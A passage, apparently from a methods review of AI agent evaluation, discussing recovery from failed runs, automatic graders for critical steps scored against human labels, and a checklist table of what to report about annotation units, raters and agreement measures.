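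A larger reversal appears when agents take over Kimi-K3's failed runs at the step that caused the failure. A model trained on examples of recovery completed more tasks than Kimi-K3 itself (16.6% against 11.6%) but met fewer of the requirements (36.4% against 39.2%). The same reversal occurred when agents took over five and ten steps later. The unit being graded may not be the only cause, because an agent passes a whole task if any of three attempts succeeds, and the paper doesn't clearly explain how it combines the three attempts into a requirements score.

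The test for critical steps is to score automatic graders against more than one version of the human labels. Qi and colleagues' method found the labelled step in 21 of the 86 coding runs, and the best alternatives found it in 15. That six-run lead is small enough to be worth checking on the 43 runs where all three raters agreed. A grader could also get credit for the share of raters who chose its step, so that all 110 runs would count.

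### What to report

| Item | Details to give |
|---|---|
| Unit | The written rule, with examples of where to split, merge and skip |
| Source of the units | Who or what divided the material, and whether raters saw anyone else's units or a model's draft |
| Raters | How many, their background and training, and how much material more than one person labelled |
| Timing | Whether agreement comes from before discussion, and whether the rule changed during labelling |
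| Cases | How many raters labelled, how many the project removed and why, and agreement with those cases included |
| Agreement | Separate figures for finding units and for labelling them, with a breakdown by type of material |
| Measure | The exact coefficient and its settings, the observed agreement, and the score expected by chance |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval, and whether it comes from drawing responses, runs or tasks |
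| Another unit | Scores and model rankings under a second reasonable unit |
| Data | Each rater's original labels, so that others can recalculate all of the above |
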